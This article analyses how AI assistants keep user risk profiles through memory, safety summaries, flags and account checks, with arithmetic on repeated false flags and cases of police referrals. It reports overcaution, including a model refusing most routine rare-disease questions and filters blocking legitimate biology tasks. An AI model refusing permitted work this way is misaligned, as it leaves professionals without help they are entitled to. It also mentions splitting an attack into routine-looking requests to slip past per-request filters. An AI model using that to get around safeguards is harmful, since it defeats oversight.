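# Persistent risk profiles of users in AI assistants: what child-welfare and pretrial screening show about their dangers

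## What a user risk profile is, and why repeated flags can mislead

A user risk profile is any stored information about a person's supposed dangerousness or vulnerability that changes how a system treats that person later. In an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, it can be a number, a sentence in a summary, a mark on an account, a stricter filter setting, or a file that a human reviewer has opened. Companies keep such information because some dangers only become visible across several conversations, but a mistaken entry can also affect how the system treats a harmless person across later conversations.

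In an ordinary week, a toxicologist at a hospital poison centre might ask an assistant how much of a common pesticide would kill an adult, how long the symptoms take to appear, and which poisons a standard blood screen misses. These questions are part of the job, but the answers would also interest a poisoner, and automated safeguards do react to them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's Claude Fable 5 model still hands toxicology requests to a less capable model because Anthropic considers the subject dual-use, meaning open to both good and harmful purposes. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked, makes that decision one request at a time. Rerouting a question does not by itself create a profile, which begins with whatever information is kept after the conversation ends.

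### Four places where information can stay

The store that users know best is personal memory, a form of long-term memory in which an assistant saves information from earlier conversations and consults it in later ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary of this memory, type in corrections, delete items or turn the feature off. The toxicologist might find the line "works in clinical toxicology" in the summary and would probably want to keep it, since it explains the questions. But OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details and sources that Memory can still draw on.

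Safety notes are separate from personal memory, and the user may never see them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes ChatGPT's version, the safety summary, as a short, time-limited note for serious cases. Turning Memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using context in this way. This use can also extend to temporary chats, which otherwise neither create nor update memories.

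Flags and limits attach to the account. A flag is a mark that an automated system or a reviewer leaves after judging a message, conversation or person to be potentially risky. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A score can therefore remain on file for five years after the conversation that would explain it is deleted. A rerouted toxicology question is not necessarily a policy violation, though, and a stored score only matters to the user if it is used in a later decision. Limits are the measures a company takes in response to flags. In June 2026, OpenAI described account-level checks, which apply extra screening to every request from an account because of its recent activity. One of its notices read, "Your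 conversations have multiple flags for possible biological safety risk."

Some risk profiles are case files kept by human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when the company's automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context and look at patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the matter, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user, who may appeal. A harmless toxicologist has the most to gain from human review, because a reviewer can understand what a poison centre does, but also the most to lose, because the reviewer can close the account.

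The toxicologist can edit only the personal memory, which is a little awkward because companies built it for convenience rather than for judging danger.

### How an assistant remembers

The language model itself does not change when an assistant "remembers" someone. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, compare long-term memory to a filing cabinet beside the model. The process runs roughly like this:

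1. During or after a conversation, software saves the transcript, condenses it into a summary, or pulls out particular facts such as a name or a preference.
2. It stores the result outside the model.
3. When the user returns, it places some of that text in the model's context, the body of text that the model processes in order to answer. The old note now sits next to the new question and can shape the reply.

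OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes several changes to how ChatGPT remembers users. The saved memories of April 2024 were notes that the system wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that keeps a running synthesis of many past chats. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip that happened in July.

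The software developer Simon Willison got an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory to print its notes. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces entries on Willison's location, programming interests and fondness for pelicans, along with usage statistics in which 7% of recent messages were rated "bad interaction quality". When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", Willison's home area, which the request had not mentioned. The sign was harmless, but a note such as "often asks about lethal doses" would carry over into unrelated requests in the same way. Willison disliked the feature but thought the details in the summary were well chosen.

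A summary has to leave something out. For the toxicologist, the damaging omission would be the reason for the questions. The profile might keep "often asks about lethal doses" but drop "for the poison centre". Memory systems also make plain mistakes. In OpenAI's own tests, the score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, still about a quarter short of full marks, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a mistake can remain after the original chat is gone. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen reports that some systems her team tested indicated that they had removed a memory when they were only suppressing it, though one reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could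 not.

### What a flag is worth

A false positive is a harmless person or request that a system flags as risky. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all users who actually pose the risk. When the base rate is tiny, even a good classifier flags mostly harmless people.

In this invented example, one user in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 90% of dangerous users and 5% of harmless ones. Among one million users, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The first check flags 90 of the dangerous users and 49,995 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is 90 out of 50,085, or about 0.18%.

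The classifier may check the same people more than once. If its errors are independent, misreading a harmless person once doesn't make it more likely to misread them again. Each new flag then multiplies the odds that a flagged person is dangerous by 0.90/0.05, or 18. After *n* flags in *n* checks, the odds are 18ⁿ to 9,999. The user counts in the table assume independent errors.

| Flags in a row | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Chance of danger if errors are independent | Chance of danger if the same error repeats |
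|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 81 | 2,500 | 3% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 73 | 125 | 37% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 0.18% |

The last column describes the toxicologist's case. A 5% false-positive rate can mean that every harmless user has a 5% chance of being flagged at each check, or that 5% of harmless users (such as toxicologists, virologists and some crime novelists) are flagged at every check and the rest never are. A company that looks only at the average rate cannot tell which is true. In the second case, the same 49,995 harmless people are flagged again at each later check, so the later flags add no evidence of danger. The chance that a repeatedly flagged user is dangerous stays near 0.18%, or falls to about 0.13% after four flags if the classifier independently misses 10% of dangerous users at each check.

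Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one false flag raises the chance of the next from 5% to 50%. Each later flag then multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by 1.8 instead of 18, and after four flags in a row the chance of danger is 1%. So multiple flags could justify anything from near certainty to little concern, depending on how much one false flag raises the chance of another.

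Deleting records after every conversation is still unsafe. When errors really are independent, four flags in separate conversations together raise the probability that a user is dangerous to 91%. A system that kept no records would calculate 0.18% each time, so it would miss a dangerous person who leaves one faint sign per conversation, which is the case safety notes are meant to catch.

### Why errors about one person repeat

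The simplest reason repeated flags can mislead is that people keep asking about the same things. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases, which were mostly routine lists of symptoms awaiting a diagnosis. After the researchers reworded the 1,115 refused cases in neutral language, the model still refused 90.7% of them. On a medical licensing exam, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science stage, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones.

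The average is much lower than those numbers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes justified triggers and so is not a false-positive rate. The average can be low even when nearly everything in one field is blocked, and someone who works in that field encounters the blocking every day. If the chance of a repeat false flag in the calculation above is 90.7%, a second flag multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.907, or about 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged.

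There is reason for caution because the team asked each question only once per wording and could not establish what caused the refusals. The blocking was also not completely consistent. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective-tissue disorder, the model answered two and refused one. The tests also predate Anthropic's August update, which by the company's own measure cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%, though toxicology remained blocked.

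Wording can also cause repeated flags. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate tasks drawn from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a biological hazard. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One hazardous task asked in bland terms for help producing a protein, and only the attached file revealed that the protein was toxic. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that act before the model reasons about the task. The researchers concluded that the filters responded to surface text, such as "toxin" or "pathogen".

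In the terms of the worked example, a flag that lands on harmless requests more often than on harmful ones has a multiplier below one, which makes it weak evidence of innocence. We can't conclude this about ordinary traffic, because the team deliberately chose legitimate tasks with alarming vocabulary and disguised the dangerous ones. But the toxicologist's questions closely resemble those legitimate tasks, and next week's questions will use the same vocabulary.

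Part of the difficulty is that ordinary questions on some subjects resemble hazardous ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) arranges questions along a line from benign to hazardous and finds that 43% of ordinary virology questions fall inside the region that holds 90% of a standard set of hazardous biology questions. With conventional refusal training, a model refused both kinds at the same rate wherever they overlapped. With a different training method, it refused only about a third of the virology questions closest to the hazardous set, while still refusing up to all of the hazardous ones. Better training can therefore reduce the problem, but someone whose questions all come from that region would still be refused often.

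Researchers' complaints are consistent with this. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan says a question about whether infected cells change in acidity was blocked, and blames the words "virus" and "replication". Nobody has verified these accounts, and people with no complaint rarely start such threads.

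Stored flags also influence later judgments, whether by a reviewer who sees three earlier flags in a file or by a model with a worrying note in its context. The fourth judgment is then based partly on the first three, although it looks like separate confirmation.

### When the record feeds itself

Companies don't observe dangerousness directly, so they use a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for what a score is meant to predict. The event might be a ban for an AI assistant, a foster placement for a child-welfare agency, or an arrest for a court. Label contamination is the distortion of such a label by the decisions, errors or unequal scrutiny of the institution that records it. If a company trained its next classifier on a list of banned accounts, a toxicologist it had banned by mistake would be a confirmed case in the training data. Companies can avoid this particular problem.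 For its August update, Anthropic wrote rules for what to allow, consulted experts, and built the training data from the rules.

A feedback loop occurs when acting on a score changes the data used to make later scores. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a measure that could start one. The company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it removes the extra sensitivity after a period with few or no violations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 15% per request and that every flag counts as a violation. A harmless user's chance of getting through 20 requests without a flag then falls from 36% to 4%. The user's record looks worse and the quiet period becomes much harder to complete, even though their behaviour has not changed. How far this happens in practice depends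 on what Anthropic counts as a violation and how many it tolerates.

A ratchet is a score or restriction that rises more easily than it falls. The simplest way to build one is to save the flags and throw away the clean checks. In the worked example, with independent errors, four flags bring the chance of danger to 91%. One clean check afterwards should bring it down to 52%, and a second to 10%. A store that records only flags stays at 91%. (The fall would be slower in real life, since dangerous people also send plenty of innocent messages.)

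Wherever a system stores information about the toxicologist, it matters whether the estimated risk rises more easily than it falls, whether early errors become entrenched in later judgments, and whether anyone can correct the profile. Assistants have carried safety information between conversations only for a short time, and outsiders see little of that information. Public agencies have used risk scores for longer. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored child-welfare reports in one Pennsylvania county since 2016, and many American courts use scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Like user risk profiles, these systems use past records to judge individuals, predict rare or hard-to-observe harms, and rely on proxy labels. Researchers have had years to study what happened to the people who were scored.

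A wrong score in child-welfare or pretrial screening can contribute to a child being taken from their parents or a defendant being jailed, while a wrong flag in an AI assistant more often means that a user is refused an answer or loses an account. Caseworkers and judges also make the final decisions in those systems, using official records of events, whereas an assistant can automatically restrict users based on their own words.

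## ChatGPT and threats of violence: a banned account, safety summaries and police referrals

The case for letting an assistant remember past conversations is strongest when one person may be about to hurt another. Someone working up to violence may not describe the whole plan in one conversation. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that his brother-in-law deserves to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask what time a particular village pub closes. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh will treat this as a question about opening hours, but read alongside Monday's messages, it looks like preparation for an attack.

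In 2026, police in Florida and in Brazil each arrested a man who had written to ChatGPT over roughly two months about killing someone. The Florida man's messages began as talk about a relationship and later turned into a plan.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 made OpenAI's handling of violent messages a public issue. The company had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier over descriptions of gun violence, according to *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (roughly, "The first person locked up after an AI called the police"), a 2026 article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. About a dozen employees took part in the internal review. OpenAI did not notify the police then because it concluded that the messages did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. It contacted Canadian law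 enforcement after the shooting.

OpenAI's staff had read the messages and the company thought them serious enough for a ban, so the problem was not that the messages had been forgotten. Some critics said afterwards that OpenAI had reported too late and set its threshold for reporting too high, while others complained that outsiders could not see what the threshold was.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge the threshold fairly, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. If 500 accounts (an invented number), including this one, had contained similar messages, a rule loose enough to catch this one would also have sent the police to 499 harmless people. If only five had, the same rule would look obviously right. OpenAI's public posts on violence don't include this count.

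Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, makes the stronger accusation that the shooter "relied heavily on ChatGPT" to plan the attack. The article, published in Futurism, supports its account of the case only with links to the outlet's earlier articles. OpenAI's reviewers apparently saw something less definite. If the shooter did plan the attack in ChatGPT, the planning happened either before the ban, when reviewers could have read it, or afterwards, through access the ban had not closed.

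The second possibility is a weakness of bans in general. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to its April 2026 post on community safety. Someone who gets around this starts again with a clean record, and someone who can't may still move to another company's chatbot. A ban stops ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but OpenAI then has no later conversation to compare with the first.

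### How a safety summary works

Safety summaries apply to users who still have their accounts. OpenAI announced them on 14 May 2026 and described them as part of a longer effort that included more than two years of work with mental-health and safety experts. OpenAI did not mention Tumbler Ridge in the announcement, so the announcement is not evidence that the shooting led to the feature.

The process starts when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and OpenAI limits it to rare, high-risk situations. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summary. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and for how long. In the invented example, Monday's summary might read, "User expressed a wish to kill his brother-in-law and described where he drinks."

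OpenAI does not use the note for general personalisation. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT takes it into account. It might then decline to give the pub's closing time, try to calm the man down, or steer him towards someone he trusts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these notes to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

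OpenAI uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious concern, which is hard to judge because a question about closing time raises no concern until something connects it to the note. The system must therefore compare notes with requests that look ordinary, or it will miss the cases that justify keeping notes. OpenAI does not explain how it handles this. If notes can affect ordinary requests, a wrong note will affect many more of a user's requests.

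### What OpenAI tested, and what it left out

To test the update, OpenAI wrote conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. OpenAI reports that when warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The model also improved within single long conversations.

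The company does not give the rates of safe responses before and after. A 52% improvement could be relative, which would take a model from 40% to 61%, for example, or it could mean 52 percentage points, which would take it from 40% to 92%. Because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, the old rate was at most 66% if the improvement is relative (100% divided by 1.52) and at most 48% if it is in percentage points.

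| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible old rate, if relative | Highest possible old rate, if percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |

On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the tests in which a threat to others emerged across conversations. This supports keeping notes between conversations, even though OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases. It is unclear how good the new system is, because a rise from 20% to 30% of tests passed would also be a relative improvement of about 50%. The update combined the notes with new training, so the notes may account for only part of the gain.

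OpenAI also scored the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so they were more reliably relevant than accurate.

OpenAI has published only the average score of 4.34, which could describe very different situations for the people concerned. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, perhaps two-thirds of the notes scored 4, with one small error each, and the rest were perfect. About the same average would result if five notes in six were perfect and the sixth was badly wrong and scored 1.

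A factual error does more harm in a note that is highly relevant to safety, because ChatGPT can ignore an irrelevant note but will act on one that describes a murder plot. If a note about a crime novelist's plot omits the words "for a novel", much as the toxicologist's profile might omit the poison centre, the note is highly relevant but false, and ChatGPT gives the novelist the treatment meant for the man with the brother-in-law.

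Even an accurate note can mislead. If someone types "I could kill my boss" after a bad shift, a note that records those words would presumably score well for factuality. The evaluators could check the note only against the conversation, not against what the person meant.

The most important missing number is the false-positive rate, or how often the system wrote a note about someone harmless. OpenAI does report how much more often ChatGPT was careful when it should have been. It also checked everyday chats for side effects and found that answers were broadly comparable with and without summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. This is reassuring for the typical user, who has no worrying note. But if one tester in a thousand had a mistaken note, that person's bad experience would be lost in the average, as the toxicologist's blocked questions are.

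The announcement also gives no retention period beyond "a limited time" and describes no way for users to read or dispute a note. A wrong note would do little harm in a week, but over a year it could alter many answers, and the user would have little chance of working out why ChatGPT had become so cautious. Expiry should at least keep suspicion of a user from only ever increasing, provided that old notes don't influence new ones. If they do, the same mistake could be copied into each new note before the old one expires.

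### From an automated flag to the police

A safety summary changes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also has a review process that can end in a ban or a call to the police, and its posts do not explain whether the reviewers see the summaries. OpenAI described the process in April 2026:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.
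2. As described earlier, a trained reviewer reads the flagged activity in context and dismisses it, bans the user or passes the case on.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a more detailed investigation assesses the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It can ban a user without doing so, and most enforcement stays between the company and the user.

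The last test uses almost the same words as the standard OpenAI reportedly applied to the Tumbler Ridge account. The April version adds that the criteria are flexible, because a dangerous user may never state the target, means and timing. OpenAI does not say whether that flexibility existed before the shooting. A looser test should flag more users who are planning violence but give few details, along with more users who have no such plans.

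According to 爱范儿, OpenAI does not report users to the police for threatening only themselves, out of respect for their privacy, and refers them to crisis lines instead. Treating these threats differently is sensible, but some people are a danger to both themselves and others. In both Florida and Brazil, the police believed that the man intended to die as well as to kill.

All of this relies on reviewers having time to read. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing material.

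In a hypothetical case where automated systems flag 10,000 conversations a day and each takes five minutes to read, OpenAI would need about 100 people reading for eight hours a day. At one minute each, about 20 people would be enough, but they would have little time to read the surrounding conversation, which is the main reason to use human reviewers. More staff would not have settled the Tumbler Ridge decision, because about a dozen people took part in that review and the difficulty was deciding where to set the threshold.

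### What the police could check

Whether a referral is fair to the user depends a good deal on what else the police can find, and in the Florida case they found a lot. 爱范儿, drawing on the *Palm Beach Post* and other coverage of the arrest warrant, reports that a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst's girlfriend broke up with him in March 2026. She did it by phone because she feared how he would react in person. She tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers. Meanwhile, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and, if she would not take him back, shooting her and then himself.

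OpenAI's systems flagged the chats, and the company reported them after human review. The FBI passed them to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with screenshots of the texts he had sent her, found a close match and arrested him on 29 May. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and written threats. The judge withheld a formal felony conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. His lawyer noted that he had no criminal record and had not actually owned a gun.

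The texts are valuable because they do not depend on how OpenAI interpreted the chats. In the earlier calculation of repeated flags, they would count as a second check whose errors are mostly independent of the first's. The guilty plea does not prove that he would have carried out the killing, but the woman was in real trouble either way.

The Brazilian case is much harder to judge. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, describes a 36-year-old farmer who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. He wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and that the person refused because a child was involved. He also said he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities.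 Investigators in Espírito Santo believed that he planned to kill his son by 20 June. They arrested him on 19 June, three days after the information reached the state police.

They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. The head of the state's cybercrime police said officers had confirmed everything the platform reported. The farmer denies meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime.

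The noose fits the investigators' theory that he was thinking about suicide, but it is weak evidence of a plan to kill the boy. The bottles could matter more once a laboratory has identified their contents. In the Florida case, the police had a frightened woman and a phone full of messages, while most of what is publicly known here about the threat to the son still comes from the chats.

The chats may be incomplete. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports the lawyer's complaint that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable, because "I would do it on Saturday" could be a confession or an answer to a question the chatbot had asked about a fictional character. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, a BBC News Brasil report, Diniz (2026) writes that experts have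 also questioned how far such messages can serve as evidence and stressed the need to examine whole conversations.

The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so it was not a finding of innocence. Prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC report appeared, and the investigation was continuing.

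If the police are right, the referral may have saved a child with a day to spare, but if the lawyer is right, a man lost nearly two months of his life over things he typed into ChatGPT. It may never be possible to tell who is right, because a necessary arrest and a needless one can both end with nobody getting hurt. OpenAI could not solve this by counting arrests as proof that its referrals were correct, because an arrest is a proxy label that the referral itself helps to produce.

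Anthropic also refers users to the police. In Bonita Springs, Florida, police arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Wilkins, citing the local outlet WINK News, reports that Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins mentions no evidence from outside the chats. If there is none, the messages that led to the referral are also the alleged crime, and a court has little else to help it correct a misreading.

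### More than 200 referrals, and new limits

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. In a 30 October post on community safety and teenagers, it published the number and wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As Rijo points out, the company did not break the total down by country or agency, report how many cases led to arrests or charges, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. The total alone does not show how many of the referrals were well founded.

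In support, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Brazilian referral cannot be among the 200, because the state police had it by mid-June, before the quarter began. The facts of that case are also in dispute, which makes it an awkward example of success.

Better data may come from the Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised to publish every six months, with anonymised examples and relevant data. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the numbers of banned accounts and ended chats. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals in which the police found independent evidence of a threat and the share in which they decided there was no threat.

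The October post also announced that ChatGPT's ordinary answers would be more conservative with information someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI did not define these warning signs and wrote that it was still working on how to recognise them reliably. It planned to begin introducing the new safeguards within weeks.

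ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems to be fixating on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. Relying on the number of ended chats risks counting the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who survived an attack and often returns to the subject might look fixated every time, and the fifth ended chat would be no better evidence than the first. The pause is at least temporary, but OpenAI has not published how many ended chats trigger it.

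If OpenAI wrongly flags a teenager over violence, their parents may be told. Since July, the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence, and it is working on a similar alert for pauses. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Because OpenAI estimates age partly from behaviour, it will mistakenly apply the teenage rules to some adults. They can prove their age through an outside verification company, but neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny describes an equivalent way to clear a mistaken warning sign.

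One of the new rules does not require a profile of the user. ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. A historian loses some useful answers but is not recorded as suspicious. A profile, by contrast, leaves most people alone and concentrates the burden on the few it flags, which is worthwhile only if it flags the right people.

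### Privacy and the duty to warn

The civil-liberties objection starts from the fact that people tell chatbots things they would not tell the police. 爱范儿 compares this with psychotherapy, which works partly because patients trust the therapist to keep their secrets. If therapists reported every violent thought to the police, patients would hide those thoughts and therapy could stop working. Some people now use chatbots for similar support, and they may hold back what they most need to deal with if they believe the company is listening. People also say "I could kill him" just to let off steam, and an automated system will not always recognise this.

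Therapists do not promise complete secrecy either. In a case at the University of California, Berkeley, a patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the police but did not warn her, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient may seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality. The Florida referral fits this principle closely, since the analyst had identified his target, set a date and described the method.

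This is a good defence of reporting the analyst but a weaker one of the system that found him. A therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, whereas OpenAI scans messages from hundreds of millions of people and its reviewers work from transcripts. 爱范儿, citing a University of Minnesota law and technology journal, explains that the US Stored Communications Act lets a platform disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. The act does not require any particular safety response, so the company largely sets its own standard without independent oversight.

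Public pressure on that standard may be lopsided. A gunman at Florida State University had talked with ChatGPT before his attack, and victims' families later sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. A harmless user with a mistaken safety note is unlikely to sue, because they probably don't know it exists. A company in this position has strong reasons to lower its threshold after a missed attack and weaker ones to raise it after a run of false positives, so the threshold could keep falling and rarely rise.

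Monitoring may discourage people from confiding in chatbots. 爱范儿 raises this possibility but cites no measurements, and the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, it would damage safety as well as privacy, because this kind of detection works only on people who write freely. The woman in Bonita Springs was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. As more arrests make the news, people who plan violence carefully may stop mentioning it to chatbots, and harmless people would then make up a larger share of those flagged.

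## OpenAI's account-level checks for cybersecurity and biology

In computer security, a harmless request and a harmful one can be worded identically, whereas a threat to kill someone is usually recognizable as a threat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might type to fix a program and a criminal to break into one. Biology has the same problem, as the toxicologist's questions about lethal doses show. Because the wording reveals so little about intent, OpenAI also counts requests that look risky, and too many of them can trigger account-level checks.

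### Why OpenAI keeps count

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, which means that it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI took this precaution without definitive evidence that the model could do so. The company concludes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the danger is best judged over whole campaigns rather than single actions.

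Someone planning to break into a hospital's network could ask on different days for a script that lists the machines on a network, an explanation of a published flaw in old server software, and a tool that copies files in bulk. The hospital's own IT staff might ask for the same things. Because only the combination is alarming, OpenAI gives accounts strikes, adds up the risk over time, and sends some cases to expert reviewers.

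A request counts as a strike only if it looks risky by itself, so this method misses attacks made up of requests that each look routine. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as a remaining risk that is under-studied. Counting strikes should catch an attacker whose requests are all slightly suspicious, but a careful attacker will try to make every request look routine. Security professionals with nothing to hide won't disguise their requests, so they may collect more strikes than the attacker.

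Some dangerous users ask openly for what they want. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some of those users received step-by-step guides and that OpenAI suspended the accounts. OpenAI can recognize an open request for a bioweapon as dangerous without tracking the user over time. But if filters on single requests let such answers through, the company has a good reason to review the account afterwards. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because that would block health researchers.

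### What happens to a flagged account

In June 2026, OpenAI explained on a help page when requests to its GPT-5.6 models get extra checks. A single request can trigger a check because of its content. If an account has recently sent "a high volume" of cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, the checks may run on every request it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of the more capable versions.

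Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the checks could also apply across ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A developer who tests a company's login page in Codex in the morning might wait longer for a recipe in ChatGPT that evening. The answer appears after a delay if the automated check finds it safe; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Where OpenAI offers the option, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these checks.

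The account-level checks are a much milder penalty than a ban, and OpenAI stresses that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. The checks are temporary but have no fixed length, because new activity that looks risky can extend them. Clicking thumbs-down on a blocked answer sends OpenAI feedback but does not immediately lift the checks. Someone whose harmless requests keep getting blocked has to contact support.

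By the end of July, OpenAI had replaced this page with a much shorter one, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which still explains the delays and blocked answers but leaves out the account-level rule and the extensions. The rules may well have stayed the same, but users then had less chance of working out why a question unrelated to biology or cybersecurity was delayed.

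### One user or a whole organisation

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, which connect to the models through a software interface called the API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes stronger measures for API access. When suspicious activity passes thresholds that OpenAI does not disclose, it may temporarily cut off access to the models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If the app's owner assigns each user a code called a safety identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may cut off the entire organisation, so one person's flagged activity at a firm of 300 developers could make the other 299 lose access too. The identifiers protect other users, but they also give OpenAI a separate record for each user.

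Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before "the 7-day period ends". This suggests that a restriction normally lasts a week, although OpenAI does not say whether new activity restarts the period.

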